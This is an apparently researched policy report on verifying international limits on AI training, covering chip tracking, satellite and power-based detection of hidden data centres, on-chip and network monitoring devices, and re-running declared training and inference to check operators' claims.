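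Much depends on which method the US government picks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and "periodic on-site audits" would be only one of several options. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a cheater could clear out a site before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but this objection is sound even if lawyers would dispute the paper's other points.

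The larger gap for verification between rivals is that the March text applies only to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, so China would learn nothing from it about the far larger American stock. An agreement could reuse the servers and software, but both governments would have to register their own chips, and Beijing would have to trust a location system built to enforce export controls against it. When Congress moved to put the three measures into the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

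The other measures would reduce China's supply of foreign chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The US still allows some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older. The bill also presses allies to stop maintaining tools in Chinese chip plants, Techkoll reports.

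China has an emerging supply chain, which Scher and colleagues say already produces some notable AI chips. Outsiders can only estimate how many. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's frontier chips to China, but they count chips by owner rather than by manufacturer. Export controls give China a strong reason to make more, and chips from Chinese plants don't appear in the records of TSMC or Nvidia. The foreign technicians who maintain the chipmaking tools are among the few outsiders who see those plants, so withdrawing them may deny China equipment but also leave Washington with less information.

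Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because production is too large and complex to hide. An agreement would therefore mainly need inspectors at known Chinese plants. Until China admits them, the Verifier's estimate of hidden chips can be no better than its estimate of Chinese output.

### The chips already sold

Even perfect tracking of new chips would miss the millions that companies bought before tracking began. Newer chips will eventually outnumber them, but Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

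Koopmanschap and Barten base their figures on work by Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million are attributed to China and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

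Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI located only 15% of the world's AI chips, or about 3 million. It looked only for the largest and most visible data centres, so a determined government should do much better. But even a small share of hidden chips would matter. If 1% of the world's chips, about 200,000, stayed hidden and matched the H100 in speed, they could do 10^27 FLOP in under five months.

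Sales records are the best place to start. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers, distributors and server makers, reasoning that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records, so they would not need to see every customer's name.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had already reached China illegally, so the number is very uncertain. The owners won't want to report chips they were never supposed to have, and a Chinese declaration that included them would confirm years of American accusations, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty. Scher and colleagues would also let governments buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to those who bring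 them in.

Customs and bank records can narrow the search. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes looking for countries that import far more AI hardware than their declared data centres need, and Ansari describes research that uses trade data to identify transit countries used to evade export controls. The payments are also large enough to attract notice. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would have cost over $300 million, and banks in many countries must report suspicious payments. These methods work best against companies and smugglers, because a government that buys chips from its own factories creates no customs record and can pay from a secret budget.

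### Searching for hidden sites

The Verifier has to find anything the records miss by its physical traces. Computing turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is often easier to recognise than the building. A 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100s fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. It usually needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

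These signs are much weaker at smaller sites. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The best-known evidence for a detection limit comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to tell from satellite pictures whether a building is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Those four drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

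Four sites are also a very small sample, since a classifier that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at that scale but leaves open whether smaller sites can be detected, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. Scher and colleagues make a similar judgement without a formal test. They expect that intelligence agencies can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100.

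Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If analysts used software to check a million buildings and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find one real site.

Electricity use is a second clue, since a data centre runs day and night while most buildings use much less power after dark. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, an average of 75 each. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts but can't tell from the load alone what causes it. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors using power data would mistake other computing for AI training.

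Power records also belong to the country under suspicion, which may refuse to share them or may generate electricity privately for the site. Combining them with satellite pictures still helps, because a building that looks ordinary may use far more power than an ordinary building would. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all the big consumers, including aluminium smelters, to check that none has become a data centre.

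All these results assume that nobody is trying to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes infrared imaging as especially promising because computers give off so much heat, but accepts that a state could conceal both the building and its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could conceivably hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. They call that range very uncertain and say they did not investigate concealment enough. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Once someone has found a suspected site, vibration sensors can help confirm what is underground. If a state is careful, a tip from an informant may be more useful than any of these methods.

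### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

The time a hidden site would need to exceed the limit in each proposed ban on large training runs shows how thorough the search for chips must be. The figures below again assume 40% utilisation, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
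| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10^24 FLOP. Satellites alone can't verify compliance, because a site with 1,000 chips, well below the size they can reliably detect, could exceed the limit in a month. That falls to 12 days if, as Scher and colleagues assume, the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and utilisation is slightly better. Enforcing the limit depends on sales records, inspections and informants to find what satellites miss.

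A site barely large enough for satellites to find would need about a month of computing to reach the 10^25 FLOP limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Building a new data centre takes longer than that, so analysts would have some time to notice the construction. They would have much less time if a state moved chips into an existing building.

Satellites are best suited to checking the limit of 10^27 FLOP proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach that limit, by which time its chips would be badly out of date. A state in a hurry would need closer to 100,000, which would draw about 100 megawatts. Satellites are less suited to checking the proposals' limits on computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban machines larger than about 10,000 H100s, almost exactly the size at which satellites become reliable, but they would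 require a licence for anything above 100, which would fit in one shipping container. Aguirre would require a licence starting at 1,000.

A high limit is thus much easier to police from space, but it permits much more powerful models and will become harder to police as algorithms and chips improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year for two more years, the 10,000 hidden chips could then train a model as capable as one trained today with 10^27 FLOP in under eleven months instead of eight years. If new chips also did twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and need half that time.

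### Many small sites

A state could also keep every site too small for satellites to find and train one model across all of them. Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of perhaps 5,000 chips. Ten such sites would have 50,000 H100s. If they worked together as efficiently as a single data centre, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in six days and 10^27 in about 19 months.

Training a model across distant sites is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model, and links between cities are far slower than cables inside a building. New training methods need fewer exchanges. By April 2026, according to Ansari, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size on a trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold in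 the strictest proposed ban. But the work shows that distance alone doesn't prevent joint training, and a government could afford much better connections than a start-up.

Dispersal does create more opportunities to get caught, since every site needs a building, staff, power and deliveries. If each of ten sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that the Verifier would find at least one is

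1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

That is almost the two-thirds chance that deterred cheating in the earlier example, even though each site alone is very likely to escape detection. The estimate is too optimistic for the Verifier, because a state would probably hide all ten sites in the same way, and a method that fools the inspectors at one site may well fool them at the rest.

### Gathering the chips together

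Scher and colleagues want governments to move nearly all AI chips into a limited number of monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only this one includes that step. Large data centres could stay where they are but would get inspectors and monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into bigger buildings. Owners would retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would have to be able to get from an international airport to any site within 12 hours.

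The proposed timetable starts with the clusters that could do the most damage soonest.

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to 10^24 FLOP, by Scher and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days at 10,000 |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days at 1,000 |
| Above 100 | Day 100 | 117 days at 100 |
| Above 16 | Year 2 | 2 years at 16 |

Each deadline falls just before a cluster at the bottom of its range could complete a banned training run. The order also suits the inspectors, because most chips are in a few very large sites that are hard to hide. The plan is weaker on the smallest clusters. The treaty text requires governments to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, while the timetable in the appendix allows two years just to register them. The slower schedule seems much more realistic.

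Consolidating AI chips in monitored buildings would make undeclared chips more suspicious. Today a room with 500 H100s might belong to a university or a start-up. Once every such cluster had moved into a monitored building, inspectors who found one elsewhere would need no further evidence of a breach. They could also watch a few hundred sites far more closely than tens of thousands.

Governments would have reasons to refuse. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that other countries could disable concentrated chips more easily if a state broke the agreement. But generals in Washington or Beijing would see the same register as a list of targets, much as Iraq feared that weapons inspections would help an attacker. Companies would also want compensation for moving costs and lost computing time.

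Scher and colleagues acknowledge that none of this forces a dishonest state to bring in the chips it has hidden. A government could deliver 99% of its chips, admit inspectors and hide the rest. If it had 5 million H100s, the hidden 1% would be 50,000 chips, enough to exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP in less than a week.

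## Monitoring devices on and around the chips

Counting every chip in a registered data centre doesn't tell inspectors what the chips are doing. A Verifier can test the jobs an operator declares by re-running parts of them, but this reveals nothing about jobs the operator left out. To find those, the Verifier needs a record of the site's activity that the operator cannot edit. Baker and colleagues describe three types of device that could supply one.

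| Device | What it records | Who must trust it | What it could leak | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The code, models and data the chip handles | Both sides, who must also trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | Anything on the chip | Skilled attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Samples or hashes of the data on a cable | Both sides, unless each can check the other's equipment | Weights and customer data | A tap misses work that never crosses its cable |
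| Analog sensors | Power draw, heat or electromagnetic signals | The Verifier, who must know that nobody has altered the sensor; the Prover, who must know that it records nothing else | Details of a model's design | Very different jobs can draw the same power |

### Features inside the chip

AI chips already contain some of the parts needed for monitoring. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its system software carries an approved digital signature. The chip's maker normally approves the software, but the parties could give that power to the Verifier. The approved software could then log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key that the operator can't read.

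Confidential computing protects data while a chip is using it. Two parties agree on a program, and each sends its data encrypted. Only that program, on that particular hardware, can decrypt the data, and the hardware signs the result. A Verifier's program could therefore examine an operator's logs without any person seeing them. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions.

Baker and colleagues sketch how these features could produce a signed record of every job:

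1. The operator loads a job and states whether it is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and the data.
2. The system software compares that statement with what the chips do. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, so the declared weights should appear in that exchange.
3. The chip signs a record of the job for later tests.
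4. A counter that can only go up stores the number of records. If it stands at 500 and the operator hands over 499, one is missing.

The second step is the hardest, because an operator could disguise a forbidden model as harmless output. An operator could also add doctored chips to a cluster, so that unaltered chips pass data to chips that keep no log. To prevent this, each chip could require a valid certificate from the others before exchanging data.

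A simpler feature would only count operations. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop part of the chip when a licensed allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

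### Why a foreign chip is hard to trust

American inspectors who relied on security features in Huawei chips would be trusting a company under the jurisdiction of the government they were inspecting. China would have a similar problem with Nvidia chips, since a feature that sends data to inspectors might also send data to American intelligence.

A dishonest designer could help a cheat by adding a hidden circuit that turns off the log, or by using its authority over firmware updates to approve one that falsifies records. It could also understate the chip's speed, which would leave the operator with capacity that nobody counts.

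To check for hidden circuits, inspectors could take chips at random, strip them layer by layer, and compare electron microscope images with the maker's disclosed design. A modern chip can have 100 layers, and the process destroys it. Laboratories could save time by working on many copies at once, each stripped to a different layer. They would still have to search the design itself for backdoors.

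Honest companies also make security mistakes. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's similar security features. New firmware can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the silicon usually means replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they expect the current and next generations to be insecure.

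### Taps between the chips

A separate device can be simpler than an AI chip, and both governments can examine its design. One such device, a network tap, copies or hashes some of the traffic between chips. This traffic includes weight updates, intermediate results, and kernels (the small programs each chip runs).

Links between individual chips carry around a terabyte of data a second, enough to fill an ordinary hard drive almost immediately, and engineers would have to modify proprietary connectors to tap them. Links between servers carry about a tenth as much and are easier to reach, but they reveal less of the chips' work. Both carry too much data to store in full, so taps would have to record random samples or process the data as it passes.

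A Verifier could re-run a few kernels from the samples to confirm that they do what the operator says. It would then have to show that the traffic could have come only from the declared job, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. If the links are encrypted, the operator must also give the keys to a machine that both sides have secured, or the tap will record only gibberish.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, the flexHEG. They would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which everything going to or from the chip would pass through. This processor could add up the work of many chips and sign a statement that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact total. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would trigger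 the erasure of the secret keys and, if the parties chose, blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.

The whole design would be open source. Users could run the device only to prove claims, or the parties could load rules for it to enforce. The agreement could let either the chip's owner or a group of states change those rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers retrofits and versions built into new hardware, and one option is to repurpose the network card.

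MIRI notes that the second computer might be easier to secure than an AI chip because its work is less demanding. But the enclosure has to withstand tampering by a government that may have it in its own building for years. Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

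### A gateway that needs no shared processor

The secure gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves the AI chips alone and hashes the data centre's traffic without using a chip that both governments must trust. Guards and inspectors would have to close every other route out of the building, including radio signals. Data leaving through the gateway would pass through these steps:

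1. The Prover and the Verifier each supply a device that generates random numbers. Both devices commit to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
2. A component called the warden overwrites the parts of each data packet's address label that a sender can normally choose. Otherwise an operator could send a secret message by using port 5000 for a zero and port 5001 for a one. At 1,000 connections a second, that trick alone would carry about 10 megabytes a day.
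3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a code.
4. The Verifier's processor calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.
5. A passive splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides a beam of light, gives the Prover a copy of that signal. The Prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
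6. The Prover's own device adjusts the timing of the hashes, in case the Verifier's processor is signalling through delays. A second splitter lets the Verifier check that this device has not altered them.

Both sides can also use splitters to watch the warden and check whether it used the agreed random numbers. The Prover keeps the original data. When the Verifier later picks hashes to check, the Prover re-runs the jobs behind them in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

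Even under deliberately wasteful assumptions, the hard drives needed to store a year of output from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. The hashes could leak information if each covered only one short piece of text, because a Verifier could hash every word in a model's vocabulary and look for matches. Hashing 100 packets together removes that risk.

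A much larger leak remains in the answers that the AI model gives. Tiny differences in arithmetic mean that a re-run does not always produce exactly the same text, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and an operator could hide a message in them. The gateway's designers put this at about 0.1 bits per token, or fragment of text. In a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak is

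200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes every re-run identical would close most of this gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released some. By comparison, an operator who faked hardware failures as a signal could send only about a thousand bits a day.

The gateway also doesn't stop hidden computing inside the building. An operator could train and run a model there, sending out only a short answer such as the best design for the next chip. The Verifier therefore needs a separate way to check whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' time.

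### Accounting for every chip-hour

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s that run all year, which gives 876 million chip-hours. The operator declares jobs that add up to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors confirm the total by re-running samples. Baker and colleagues would convert the declared work back into time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the declared jobs account for 833 million chip-hours. The remaining 43 million are about 5% of the total, equivalent to 5,000 chips running all year. That would be enough for six secret training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

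The gap may have an innocent explanation, because it disappears if the chips ran at 38% utilisation. An error of two percentage points in that one estimate would account for 5,000 chips. The accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.8% to rule out even one secret run of 10^25 FLOP. An operator could also free nearly 5% of its chips by raising utilisation on its declared jobs to 42% without reporting it, and the accounts would still balance.

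Real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. If the Verifier assumes a high figure, honest but inefficient operators will fail the check, while a low figure leaves room to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators to reach the assumed efficiency. Frequent accounts would also help, because a 5% gap over a year could conceal all 100,000 chips working on a secret job for 18 days, which a monthly account would show at once.

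Power meters seem to offer an independent check, since every operation uses energy. The trouble is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If a declared job could honestly use anything from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours, the operator can run it for 80 and spend the other 20 on secret work. In general,

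hidden operations ≤ (highest plausible honest energy − lowest possible energy) / energy per hidden operation.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared job leaves free.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. This upper limit is cautious because it assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, but a schedule designed to keep energy use looking normal could still hide at least 41% of capacity. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including re-running the declared work under known operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

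For 100,000 chips, 5.9% would equal the full capacity of 5,900 chips. On this evidence, power readings can't quite guarantee an error as low as the 5% in the example, even with a great deal of help from other checks.

### Recognising hidden training

Power readings are better at showing what kind of job a chip is running. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights. The chip also reports its own power use, but the operator's software controls those reports and could replay old ones.

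They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. The best disguise mixed inference with updates to a small part of the model. A detector that hadn't been trained on this disguise caught it 48 to 88% of the time, and adding a rule to detect the dip raised that to at least 98%.

A detector can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, instead of learning what cheating looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

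The detector's weak point is the recording of honest work it learns from. Kimpson used 340 five-second stretches to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 stretches of training made the detector miss the hidden run that most resembled honest work, and no alarm revealed that the recording had been contaminated. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and occasionally run disguised training themselves to check that the alarm goes off. The test was also limited to a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than frontier models.

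A meter on a site's main power supply would be much cheaper than one on every chip. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated an operator who varied the work in each cycle to blur that rhythm. The strongest version escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93 to 267%.

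Those figures are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data. The false-alarm rate was 0.1% per day-long observation, so monitoring 300 sites every day would produce about 110 false alarms a year. The method is also useful only where an agreement forbids all training. At a site allowed to train one model, secretly training another would produce much the same rhythm in power use.

### Checking that memory is empty

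A hidden training run has to store its partly trained model somewhere. Inspectors could make that difficult by filling the cluster's memory with random data and then asking the machines to return it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns all of it has little room for anything else. Baker and colleagues suggest building this check into network taps.

Inspectors could check for a hidden model by filling most of a server's memory with random data and reading it back. If a server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory stores and returns 990 gigabytes, at most 10 gigabytes remain for a hidden model, enough for about 5 billion weights at two bytes each. Sending the data takes about ten seconds over a link of 100 gigabytes a second. The operator could cheat by moving the model to another machine or a hard drive during the test, so inspectors would have to test all connected storage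 together or cut the links first. The result applies only to the moment of the test, and legitimate jobs would have to stop while it ran.

### Spying and remote shutdown

A device that can detect a secret training run might also be used to steal secrets. The risk is obvious for a network tap, since the weights themselves may pass through it, but it also applies to power sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals. Their detector worked almost as well with readings 256 times less frequent, so an agreement could limit how much detail sensors record. They didn't test whether the less frequent readings would still reveal a model's design.

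Baker and colleagues propose that both countries use identical, simple devices with published designs. Each side could take apart a random sample to check for anything added to the design. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site with the host watching. This would make it harder to send data out or for a hostile Verifier to send a sabotage command to thousands of devices at once.

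Remote shutdown is a greater danger with devices that enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG could block its chip unless the device received a software update about every three months. Whoever controlled the updates could disable a country's AI industry by withholding one. Petrie and colleagues would design the tamper response so that nobody could trigger it remotely, and they discuss a list of workloads that no later rule could forbid.

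Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a milder licensing system in which the Prover's own chips issue the licences and the Verifier can see each licence but not refuse it. Rival governments would probably find this system easier to accept. It would still expose hidden clusters that needed licences, but the Verifier could not shut them down.

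### Pilots and readiness

Two companies are building test systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and is also working on memory wipes and power analysis. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan there and publishes its findings, including failures.

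Amodo's description of the two projects gives no results. The closest thing to published results is separate work by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson, all of it using an H200 that Amodo hosts. Those experiments tested a power probe on one chip, a much smaller task than monitoring a data centre.

Baker and colleagues give no date, unlike Harack and colleagues, who thought a few years of serious effort might be enough. They expect states to be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip systems until researchers make substantial progress, and suggest accepting large margins of error at first. Ansari reports an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use.

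Taps and sensors could arrive sooner because technicians can fit some of them to existing machines. Precise monitoring might need one device per chip, or millions in all. One device per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. The gateway needs far fewer devices. Its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, but they had not tested the design in hardware when they published it.

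## Re-running declared training and inference

Hashes and signed logs stop an operator from changing its account later, but they do not show that the account was true to begin with. Power readings cannot confirm that the declared work really ran, so Kimpson and colleagues had to assume it did. The most direct check is to repeat some of the work. If the Verifier starts from the declared weights, data and code and gets the declared result, the operator was probably telling the truth. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already provides for re-running declared jobs.

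### Shavit's scheme for training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could do this for a large training run:

1. At random moments, the firmware on each chip calculates a hash of the weights in the chip's memory and stores it. An operator who knew the moment in advance could swap in harmless weights.
2. The Prover keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at regular stages. The Verifier receives only hashes of these.
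3. Inspectors read the stored hashes from a random sample of chips and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the Prover must identify the transcript of the run that produced it.
4. The Verifier picks segments of the transcript at random. A segment runs from one saved stage to the next.
5. The Prover loads those segments into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured and cut off from outside networks. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, then repeats the training from the earlier stage.
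6. The cluster compares the recomputed weights with the saved ones and reports whether they match.

A segment passes if

distance between saved and recomputed weights < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance for rounding errors. The Verifier learns the outcome without seeing the weights or the data.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s, each storing a hash about every ten days. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run that uses twice a limit of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, they would need to examine 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

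The comparison of saved stages comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was theirs. Other researchers soon found ways to fake the evidence. A state hiding a forbidden run would be harder to catch than the model thief the method was designed to catch, because the state knows the model's true history and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the training. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem.

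As a partial defence, the rules could require every run to start from weights produced by a known random number generator, so that a Prover cannot present one long forbidden run as several short permitted ones. They could also require the Prover to hand over hashes of the data and settings before training begins, which would stop it from inventing an innocent history to fit the finished weights. Hashing the data in advance fails for much reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the training data do not exist until the run is under way.

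### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the Verifier checks n of them, each chosen independently, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 1% and n at 300, the chance of detection is about 95%. The length of the run hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on a million segments as on ten thousand. The data centre in the earlier example, with 100,000 H100s, did about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If its operator disguised a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP as a harmless job, about 0.8% of the year's work would be falsely declared. Three hundred checks spread evenly over that work would catch it about 91% of the time.

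Small, concentrated violations are much harder to find. A developer could train on banned biological data for ten segments out of a million and report the rest honestly. Three hundred random checks would then have a 0.3% chance of finding any of the ten, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 300,000 checks. The Verifier could improve the odds by always checking certain parts of a run, such as the last stages before release, but a Prover who knew which parts were always checked would put the violation elsewhere.

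The chance of detection is also lower if the checks are not independent. Inspectors might save time by re-running 30 blocks of ten consecutive segments. If the false segments are also consecutive, the inspectors have in effect made about 30 checks, and their chance of detection drops from 95% to about 26%. The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If the tolerance is so loose that half of the false segments pass, 300 independent checks give a 78% chance of detection.

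Saving more copies of a model's weights during training reduces the computation needed for each check but takes more storage. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, use Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. It took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and one copy of its weights fills about 810 gigabytes. Ten thousand copies would fill 8.1 petabytes, and re-running 300 of the segments between copies would repeat 3% of the training, which would take 1,000 H100s about a month. With 100,000 copies, re-running 300 segments would take about three days, but the copies would fill 81 petabytes. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

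### Why an honest re-run may not match

AI chips store numbers with few digits and round them as they go, so the order of additions affects the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, it has to round −65,503 to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. Chip designs group additions differently. On one short sum whose correct answer is 0.002, Nvidia's A100 returned 0.002 and its L40S returned 0.

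The number of requests that a chip handles together, called the batch size, can also change the order of additions. A tiny difference in the result can make the model choose another word, which then changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

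A suspicious Verifier has to account for these differences, even though an ordinary customer can ignore them. An operator could hide a message in them, as the discussion of the secure gateway showed. It could also secretly serve a compressed copy of the declared model. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 takes a quarter of the memory, which frees capacity for undeclared work. Or it could slip an undeclared request into a batch of declared ones. In each case, the operator could blame any mismatch on rounding.

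### Measuring the noise

Karvonen and colleagues expect re-runs to differ and measure whether the differences are larger than rounding can explain. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks one partly at random. The random numbers come from a seed, so a Verifier who uses the same seed should nearly always pick the same token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When tokens don't match, the method measures how far the operator's token fell short of the Verifier's choice, and it averages this over many tokens. Rounding changes the choice only when the top candidates are nearly tied, so the gaps it causes are smaller than those from a different model.

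The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on A100 and H200 chips. They could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original using 300 tokens (a few paragraphs of text), with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method requires nothing extra from the operator, and the Verifier can process a finished text three to five times faster than the operator generated it.

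The standard test was less reliable when honest answers came from a mixture of chips. For the largest model, the mixture widened the normal range so much that the test missed a slight increase in the randomness of word choice. Using the same chips and software on both sides solved this.

A variant that compares the model's internal values needs only two tokens to recognise a 4-bit copy. But an operator could write any text and calculate matching internal values afterwards, so this variant does not show that the model generated the text. The token test still detected the compression when the operator adjusted the randomness to hide it, but this was only one disguise, and a state's engineers would try many more.

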